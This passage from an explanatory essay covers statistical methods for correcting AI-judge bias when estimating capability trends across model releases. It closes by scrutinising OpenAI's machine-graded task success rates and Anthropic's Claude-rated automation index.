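Dorner and colleagues also measured the multiplier on real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they used one language model's answers as the answer key for others. The best possible multiplier stayed below 2, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the multiplier a little, to slightly above 2 for a model 5% less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

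Larger savings are possible when judging is easier than doing the task, or when the evaluator has enough data to train a specialised grader. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit on PPI's savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. Judging may be easier than doing the task for a grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines, like the one Luong and colleagues built for Olympiad proofs.

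A multiplier of 2 at every release would reduce the standard error of the trend's slope by only 29%. The limit is also most likely to apply to the newest release, which has a large effect on the slope because it is at the end of the line. In the running example, Rogan-Gladen with pooled error rates seems to avoid the limit, since its standard error of 1.3 is equivalent to having about two and a half times as many human grades. But it assumes constant error rates, which is least safe for the newest models.

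### Which releases should people grade?

Choosing the right answers to grade can save more than a learned grader does. If the true trend is a straight line and individual grades are equally noisy, the variance of the slope is inversely proportional to

the sum over releases of *n* × (distance from the middle period)².

With 40 human grades per release, the sum is 40 × (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 400. Moving all 200 grades to releases A and E raises the sum to 100 × 4 + 100 × 4 = 800, which halves the variance. In the running example, the standard error falls from 2.1 to 1.4 points per release. Reaching a standard error of 1 would take about 400 human grades instead of 870, or about 270 if combined with machine grades.

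However, with human grades from only A and E, the evaluator would learn nothing about the releases in between. If the true pass rates were 20, 25, 30, 55 and 80%, the fitted slope would still be 15 points per release, but progress would have sped up from 5 points per release to 25. With 40 human grades for each of the five releases, a standard test for curvature would detect this change in about two samples out of three.

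Machine grades of B, C and D might show a bend, but without human grades of those releases, the evaluator could not tell whether the systems or the machine grader's error rates had changed. As a compromise, people could grade mostly answers from A and E, but still grade some from every release. The table gives standard errors for four ways of dividing 200 human grades. The "bend" is C's pass rate minus the average of A's and E's, estimated from human grades alone.

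| Human grades for A, B, C, D, E | Slope, human grades alone | Slope, tuned PPI | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 9.1 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Cannot be estimated |
| 80, 0, 40, 0, 80 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| 70, 20, 20, 20, 70 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 11.7 |

The last division looks like the best default. It keeps most of the gain in precision and gives each middle release more than Arawjo's minimum of 15 grades. But 20 grades are a weak check on any one release, because the estimated gap between human and machine grades has a standard error of almost 9 points.

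Grading mainly the first and last releases also requires knowing which release will be last. If the developer publishes release F, the middle of the series moves to halfway between C and D. Each human grade for E then counts 2.25 in the sum instead of 4, while each grade for A counts 6.25. The old grades are still useful, but the evaluator needs a new batch for F. Every release's answers are worth storing so that people can grade more of them later.

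### Grading the same questions for every release

If all the releases answer the same questions, people can grade answers to the same sample of questions each time. This helps most when comparing neighbouring releases. Suppose that once a release answers a question well, all later releases do too. Grading the same questions for D and E then reduces the variance of the difference between them by two-thirds, compared with grading separate random samples. With 40 grades per release, it reduces the variance of the slope by only 5%. The sampling errors of neighbouring releases are correlated, so they mostly cancel in the difference between them but not in a slope across the whole series.

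Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied such comparisons for translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* On six datasets, grading the same inputs for both systems was generally more efficient. They also show that when machine scores are plentiful, the share of human grades that a metric saves is about the squared correlation between the difference in the two systems' human grades and the difference in their metric scores.

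The correlation between the differences can be much lower than the correlation for either system. In the running example, ρ² is 0.47 at D and 0.38 at E, but the squared correlation between the differences is only 0.20 if the grader's mistakes on the two releases are independent. If the grader tends to make the same mistake on both answers to a question, the mistakes cancel in the difference and the correlation is higher.

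### Stratified samples

*Stratified sampling* divides the answers into groups and takes a random sample from each. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) shows that this can make PPI considerably more precise when the machine grader is more accurate on some groups than on others.

The machine's verdict is a convenient way to group answers. At release A, the grader is correct on 59% of the answers it passes and 96% of those it fails. A random sample of 40 would contain about 12 passes and 28 fails. The best division is 20 of each, which lowers the standard error from 5.0 to 4.6 points, compared with 6.3 for human grades alone. At release C, the grader is correct on 85% of both groups, and the best division brings almost no gain. Using the best division at every release lowers the standard error of the slope from 1.6 to 1.5.

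The evaluator has to weight each group by its share of the release, because the 20 passes represent 290 answers and the 20 fails represent 710. Without weights, the estimate of A's pass rate from the 40 human grades would be about 31% instead of 20%.

Stratifying does not remove the limit on how many human grades a judge can save, because Dorner and colleagues' theorem on the best possible precision still applies within each group. In their experiments on frontier models, adding a judge to a stratified human sample rarely did better than doubling the number of human grades.

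### Hand-picked samples

A correction term can be badly wrong if someone chooses by hand which answers people grade. An evaluator might ask people to grade only the answers whose machine grades seem uncertain, or let them pick answers that look easy. Suppose the machine grader in the running example is right about 95% of easy answers, which make up five-sevenths of the total, and 60% of hard ones, so it is still right about 85% overall. Easy and hard answers are equally likely to be good. The table shows the expected slope if the evaluator calculates a separate correction for each release but ignores how the answers were chosen.

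| Answers that people grade | Corrected slope |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 15 |
| Only easy answers | 12 |
| Only hard answers | 22.5 |
| Only answers that the machine passed | 19.5 |

The correction is too small if people grade only easy answers and too large if they grade only hard ones. If they grade only answers the machine passed, they can find bad answers it passed but not good answers it failed, and the estimated pass rate for release A is −12%, which is impossible. Collecting more human grades in the same way would make these slope estimates more precise but would not remove their bias.

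Arawjo advises researchers who cannot sample at random to say so, but still considers corrected tests worthwhile. In the simulations, tests that compared the same items across conditions tolerated mild departures from random sampling best. This view may be reasonable for deciding whether two systems differ, but it seems too generous for estimating a trend. The slopes from hand-picked answers in the table are wrong by 3 to 7.5 points per release, compared with 4.5 points for the uncorrected machine grades.

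### Letting early grades guide later ones

In *adaptive sampling*, the evaluator uses earlier grades to decide what people should grade next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for websites where people vote between two models' answers. These sites may favour comparisons between closely ranked models or give new models extra votes. The method divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair, then adds machine predictions with a PPI-type correction.

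Without these weights, the most frequently compared pairs have too much influence on the ranking. The usual formula gives each model a single strength score, and if real preferences are more complicated, the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited votes. With the weights, adaptive sampling reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments. But Sargent and colleagues prove that if the judge is imperfect, the site has to keep choosing some comparisons at random.

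An evaluator following a trend could apply the same idea by having people grade 20 random answers from each release before deciding how to divide the other 100 grades. If the middle releases look unremarkable, the evaluator can add 50 grades each to A and E, which gives the 70-20-20-20-70 division. If a middle release looks odd, it can get some of those 100 grades instead. A simple average of the two batches can be slightly biased because the second depends on the first. The evaluator should therefore record each answer's chance of selection and use it to weight the grade.

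No answer should have a zero or very small chance of being selected for human grading. An answer with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 answers in the correction, so a single disagreement between the human and machine grades on it would move a release's estimated pass rate by 10 points.

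## How can one test whether a reported trend is biased?

A machine-graded trend can be wrong even when the judge agrees closely with people, and on some measures higher agreement is associated with a higher risk of a false finding. Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the conditions did not really differ, ran standard significance tests on the judge's raw scores, and counted how often the tests reported a difference anyway, which should happen about 5% of the time. On five-point rating scales, the risk of a false positive was greatest for most agreement measures when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99.

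This happens because agreement depends mostly on the judge's random error, which is usually much larger than its systematic error. Less random error improves a judge's agreement with people, but it also makes comparisons more precise, so a small systematic error is more likely to look like a real difference. Suppose a judge scores 500 answers from each of two equally good releases, the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge scores the second release 0.2 points too high. If the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its agreement with people is about 0.47, and a standard test reports a false difference about 42% of the time. If the random error is only 0.3 points, agreement rises to 0.95 and the false positive rate to 86%. The risk eventually falls because agreement can be very close to 1 only when both kinds of error are small.

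For pass/fail grades, researchers often use Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A higher κ lowers the risk, but in Arawjo's simulations the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a κ of 0.81. The grader in the running example has a κ of 0.70 on the pooled labelled sample, which is conventionally called "substantial agreement", yet the slope estimated from its grades is 30% too low.

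In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six language models from six companies graded 860 real essays on four topics. Their average score agreed substantially with the average of two trained human raters (κ = 0.66). The machine scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The models had scored one topic about 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low. If the topics had been successive releases, an evaluator could have published the difference in machine scores as progress.

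In a second demonstration, which used synthetic data, the judge's bias hid a real gain. A new version of a writing tool was 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale but wrote shorter text, and the judge gave longer text higher scores. The judge's agreement with people was 0.83, yet its scores showed no difference between the versions. A correction based on 15 human grades per version estimated the gain at 1.43 points.

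A trend can still be biased even if the machine and people agree perfectly on a small sample. If the machine matches people on all 30 labelled answers, its true agreement rate could still be as low as about 90%, which could flatten the trend's slope by a fifth. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements per condition, one in each direction, so that the correction does not treat the machine as perfect.

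A test for a biased trend has to measure how the grader's errors change over time. Any human grades in the test must not have been used to tune the grader. Arawjo counts even informal changes as tuning, such as editing the prompt after looking at a few disagreements.

### Does the gap change over time?

The most direct test is to subtract the machine grade from the human grade for every labelled answer and fit a line to the differences against release number. A rising line means the machine slope is too low, and a falling line means it is too high.

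In the running example, the gap rises by an average of 4.5 points per release, with a standard error of 1.9 when people have graded 200 answers. The test would therefore detect the 30% damping, by giving a statistically significant result, in only about two samples out of three. If the damping were 15%, the test would detect it less than 40% of the time. To detect damping of 30% in four samples out of five, people would need to grade about 280 answers spread evenly across the releases, or slightly fewer than 200 if they graded mostly the first and last releases.

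This test detects bias in the slope from any cause, because the slope of the gaps is the amount that PPI adds to the machine slope. It cannot separate damping from grader drift. If the two cancel, the test correctly finds no bias, but they may no longer cancel at the next release. A straight line also misses a gap that widens in the middle of the series and then closes, so the evaluator should plot the gap for each release.

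A non-significant result can still be consistent with a large bias. Suppose the estimated rise in the gap is 2 points per release, with a 95% interval from about −1.7 to 5.7. If the machine slope is 10.5, the true slope could be anywhere from 8.8 to 16.2. Reporting only that the test "found no evidence of bias" would mislead readers by hiding this range.

### Are the error rates stable?

The evaluator can also calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for early and late releases. This checks the assumption behind a pooled Rogan-Gladen correction, and it shows which kind of mistake has become more common.

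The labelled sample contains few of the most informative answers. Releases A and B together have about 22 good answers with human grades, and D and E together have about 22 bad ones. If specificity fell from 85% in the early pair to 70% in the late pair, the comparison would detect the change in only about 28% of samples.

The same 200 grades give much stronger evidence of damping if the evaluator assumes constant error rates. Pooled across releases, they give a damping factor of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.05, which rules out a factor of 1. An evaluator can therefore be almost certain that this grader would flatten the trend if its error rates were constant, but still have little evidence that they were.

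To help with that doubt, the evaluator can also compare the share of machine-passed answers that people pass early and late. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are constant, this share should rise as the systems improve, from about 68% for A and B to 94% for D and E. The labelled sample would usually be large enough to show a rise of that size. If the share stays flat, the grader behaves more like the unit tests in METR's study of software patches, and the machine trend may be too steep.

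Comparing error rates does not show why they changed. It also misses offsetting changes within a period, such as when a grader becomes stricter on short answers and more lenient on long ones. For ratings on a scale, the equivalent check is to compare the average machine score for each human score, early and late.

### Artificial releases with known trends

An evaluator can test the whole method on data where the right answer is known, by building artificial releases out of labelled answers:

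1. Set aside half of the labelled answers for estimating any correction.
2. Sort the other half into good and bad answers by human grade.
3. Draw answers from the two groups, with replacement, to make five artificial releases with chosen pass rates, such as 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80%.
4. Run every step of the real analysis on them, including weighting, shrinkage and smoothing, and record the slope.
5. Repeat with other true slopes, including zero and negative ones, and plot the recovered slope against the true one.

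The points fall along the diagonal if the method is unbiased, and along a flatter line if it damps the trend. The slope of that line is the damping factor of the whole analysis, not only of the grader, so the test is good at exposing mistakes that are hard to see in a formula, such as pooling a correction term over all the releases.

But the result depends on how the evaluator draws the answers. Drawing them by human grade imposes label shift, so the grader's error rates cannot change. If the evaluator instead draws different proportions of machine-passed and machine-failed answers, this imposes covariate shift and makes the machine trend too steep. The table shows the recovered slope divided by the true slope for the running example's grader.

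| Method | Drawn by human grade | Drawn by machine grade |
|---|---|---|
| Machine grades alone | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| One pooled correction term | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled error rates | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| PPI, separate correction terms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who ran only the first version would conclude that pooled Rogan-Gladen was safe, but in the second version it doubles the trend. Neither version can show which column is closer to reality, because both use the same 200 answers and each builds in its own assumption about how the systems improve. Running the test 10,000 times adds no information about the grader, because every run still relies on only about 100 good and 100 bad answers.

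### Predicting the newest human grades

A harder test is to hide the human grades for the newest release, predict its pass rate from the machine grades and the older human grades, and compare the prediction with the pass rate from the hidden grades. This imitates the situation when a developer publishes a new model before people have graded it, and it is the best of these tests for finding drift on stronger systems.

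This test is weak because the hidden sample is small. In the running example, the raw machine score for release E is 9 points too low, but a test with 40 human grades would detect this error only about one time in three. A pooled Rogan-Gladen correction based on the first four releases predicts E's score correctly on average, with a standard error of about 5.5 points. The 40 hidden grades add another 6.3 points of uncertainty, so even a 15-point difference between the prediction and the human result could be due to chance.

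Repeating the test along the series gives a little more evidence. The evaluator predicts C from A and B, then D from A through C, then E from A through D. If all three errors have the same sign, that suggests the correction is missing something, though three unbiased predictions would also err in the same direction about a quarter of the time by chance. Passing the test does not guarantee that the correction will work for the next release, as the corrected image scores for Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed.

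The hidden grades have to come from the new release. In the essay demonstration, the human-rated examples used to set up the judges came from other topics and did not reveal which topics the judges would overrate. After the test, the evaluator should return the hidden grades to the labelled sample so that the final estimate includes them.

### Regrading old answers

An evaluator who has stored the answers can grade them again with the current grader, without new human grades. Suppose the grader's prompt changed before release D, and the evaluator regrades all 1,000 of A's answers with the new prompt. If 10% of the verdicts change, equally often in each direction, the difference in the pass rate has a standard error of 1 point, so a 3-point shift in leniency would be easy to detect. Grading the answers twice with the same prompt shows how many verdicts change by chance.

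A large shift means that the original series mixed two measuring instruments, but it does not show which was closer to the human grades. A shift of zero is only weak evidence that the trend is unbiased, since the running example's unchanging grader would also show no shift.

### One model for graders and releases

The UK AI Security Institute's *Skewed Score* (2025) shows how to make several of these checks in one analysis. It uses Bayesian generalised linear models, which are regressions that can handle both pass/fail grades and ratings. In the model, the score depends on whether a person or a machine graded the answer and on properties of the answer, such as its length or the system that wrote it. The evaluator estimates the grader's bias and the systems' quality together, with uncertainty for both.

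To test a trend, the model needs a term that lets the machine's slope differ from the human one:

log-odds of a pass = constant + *a* × release + *b* × machine + *c* × machine × release.

The variable "machine" is 1 for a machine grade and 0 for a human one. The coefficient *b* measures general leniency, and *c* measures bias in the trend. In the running example, *b* is about zero because the human and machine averages are both 50%. The human slope *a* is about 0.68 per release and *c* is about −0.23, so the machine's slope is about two-thirds of the human slope on this scale. Without *c*, the evaluator would find no grader bias and would fit one slope to all the grades, most of which come from the machine.

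This approach can also help explain a bias. Adding terms for answer length and its effect on the machine's grades can show whether the gap between human and machine grades has grown because later releases write longer answers.

A Bayesian model starts from a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. A cautious analyst might centre the prior for *c* on zero, which shrinks the estimated bias even though it seems neutral about the grader. On the scale of pass rates, if the data suggest a bias of 4.5 points per release with a standard error of 1.9, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1.9, the estimate falls to about 2.25. The corrected slope is then 12.75, still well below 15, so half of the damping remains.

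### What to report when the tests are inconclusive

With a few hundred human grades, the tests will often fail to settle the matter. The evaluator should then publish the competing slopes side by side, with the assumption behind each. For the running example, the average results would be:

| Estimate | Slope | 95% interval | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 15 | 10.9 to 19.1 | People graded a random sample |
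| Machine grades alone | 10.5 | 9.6 to 11.4 | The machine's error does not change along the series |
| PPI++, separate corrections | 15 | 11.9 to 18.1 | People graded a random sample |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled error rates | 15 | 12.5 to 17.5 | Sensitivity and specificity are constant |

A reader can see that the most precise estimate differs from the others. Publishing only the machine slope would hide this, and so would publishing only a corrected one, since readers could not tell how much of the result came from the correction. Because the intervals use some of the same data, the proper test of the difference is the line fitted through the gaps, not whether the intervals overlap.

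The evaluator can also report *sensitivity bounds*, the lowest and highest slopes that plausible error rates allow. (The term doesn't refer to the grader's sensitivity.) If the error rates are constant and the damping factor lies between 0.6 and 0.8, a machine slope of 10.5 implies a true slope between 13.1 and 17.5. If sensitivity and specificity can each be anywhere from 80% to 90% in any release, the bounds widen to 10.7 and 19.3, before allowing for sampling error. The true slope is steepest if the grader starts lenient and becomes strict, and flattest if the reverse happens.

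Those bounds are about as wide as the interval from the 200 human grades alone. So if the evaluator cannot rule out drift of 5 points either way, the other 4,800 machine grades add almost no reliable information. An allowance of 5 points is not extreme, since changing the examples in a judge's prompt moved its specificity by almost 40 points in the study of video question answering described earlier.

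The direction of a trend is often easier to defend than its size. The true pass rate could have stayed at 20% throughout the series only if the grader's specificity had fallen from 85% to about 33% by release E. An evaluator can report this tipping point and let readers judge whether such a fall is believable. Here it probably isn't, so the systems almost certainly improved, but the gain may have been 11 points per release or 19.

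### OpenAI's task success rates

In September 2026, two AI companies published machine-graded trends that bear on how quickly AI is taking over AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents succeed at the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. An "agentic classifier" judged the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them and found that success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July.

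The post does not report how often the classifier agrees with people in any month. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and says that metrics of this kind are "complex to develop and validate". The series includes only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome, so the classifier may often have had firm evidence to use. But these tasks may also be unusually well defined, so their trend may not match the trend for other tasks.

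OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. This does not bias the trend if successes and failures are always equally likely to be uncertain, but it can if one becomes more likely to be uncertain than the other.

| Failures left out in January | Failures left out in July | Reported success rate | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% → 60% | 10 points |
| 20% | 40% | 50% → 67% | 17 points |
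| 40% | 20% | 57% → 60% | 3 points |

Failures could become harder to recognise as agents write more convincing work, which would steepen the trend. Better records of what the agents did could make failures easier to recognise and flatten it. An outsider needs the number of uncertain tasks in each month to calculate bounds on the true change. For example, if the reported rate excludes uncertain tasks and rose from 60% to 70%, and 20% of tasks were uncertain in both months, the true change would be between a fall of 12 points and a rise of 28. These extremes assume that all the uncertain tasks succeeded in one month and failed in the other. A human check of a few dozen uncertain tasks per month would narrow the range considerably.

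The tasks within each group may also have changed. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within a group have become harder in ways that the time estimate misses, the reported trend understates the agents' improvement. Human help works in the other direction, because a task can count as a success after a researcher has steered the agent. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. If researchers have become better at intervening, some of the rise is due to their improvement rather than the agents'.

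### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share of work at this level at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise happened in the five months from March to August.

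IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, describes the method behind Anthropic's index. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, compiled about 15,000 tasks, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude researched how the work was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. News reports of the index mention no comparison with human ratings, so an outsider would first have to ask whether Anthropic made one, and for which months.

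The judge put under 1% of tasks at AL4 in February, so its false-positive rate for AL4 must have been about 1% or less that month. If the rate was still that low in August, the true August share was at least 25%, and higher if the judge also missed some tasks that Claude was leading.

But the false-positive rate could have risen. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, so at least 64% was exactly one level below the threshold. Tasks just below a threshold are the easiest to misgrade as above it, and there may have been far fewer of them in February. The table shows what a reported 26% would imply under different error rates.

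| AL4 tasks that the judge recognises | Other tasks that it wrongly puts at AL4 | True share at AL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 26% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 9% |

If the rise were entirely due to judge error, the judge would have misclassified about a quarter of the other tasks in August but almost none in February. That seems unlikely, so Claude's role has probably grown a good deal. The reported rise of about 25 points could still be too large or too small. We can't tell which from the fact that Claude rates its own family's work, because estimates of self-preference vary so much.

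The threshold can also change the shape of the series, even when every grade is correct. Suppose automation levels follow a bell curve across tasks, and the whole curve moves up at a steady pace. If the share above the threshold goes from 1% to 26%, it rises about 6 points in the first half of the period and 19 in the second, so steady progress would look like acceleration. Publishing the share of work at every level for every month would let outsiders check for this.

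The task list raises a different problem, because it comes from July. If Anthropic rated February's work on the same list, the index leaves out tasks that people did in February but had dropped by July, and it includes tasks that became common only because AI had made them easy. If it used a separate list for February, the two figures describe different work. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on what the index is meant to measure. The weights matter too, since an index that weights every category equally can move very differently from one that weights categories by hours of work.

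Staff could estimate the true share to within about 6 points by rating only 200 random tasks from August, without knowing Claude's verdict. The estimate would depend on the quality of their ratings. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that a survey of staff about their use of the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Among its reasons were the sample size, the framing and granularity of the questions, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Ratings of specific tasks, made with the work records at hand, should be more reliable than general impressions.

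| What an outsider would need | OpenAI's success rates | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades from each period | Blind verdicts on random tasks from every month, including the uncertain ones | Blind ratings of random tasks, at least for February and August |
| Error counts | Wrongly labelled successes and failures, by month and task length | Tasks on the wrong side of the line between AL3 and AL4, by month |
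| Grader history | Classifier version and prompt for each month, and old sessions regraded with the latest version | Judge version and prompt for each month, and old records rerated with the latest version |
| Counts behind the averages | Tasks and uncertain outcomes per month, and the source of the time estimates | Share of work at every level, category weights, and the task list used for each month |

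METR, an outside evaluator, has already spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. In November 2026, it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two of METR's caveats. The acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. News coverage of the review does not mention a test of the automation index.

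Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That objection is much weaker for most of the items in the table. For example, a competitor could learn almost nothing about how to train a model from a monthly count of how often a judge disagreed with people.
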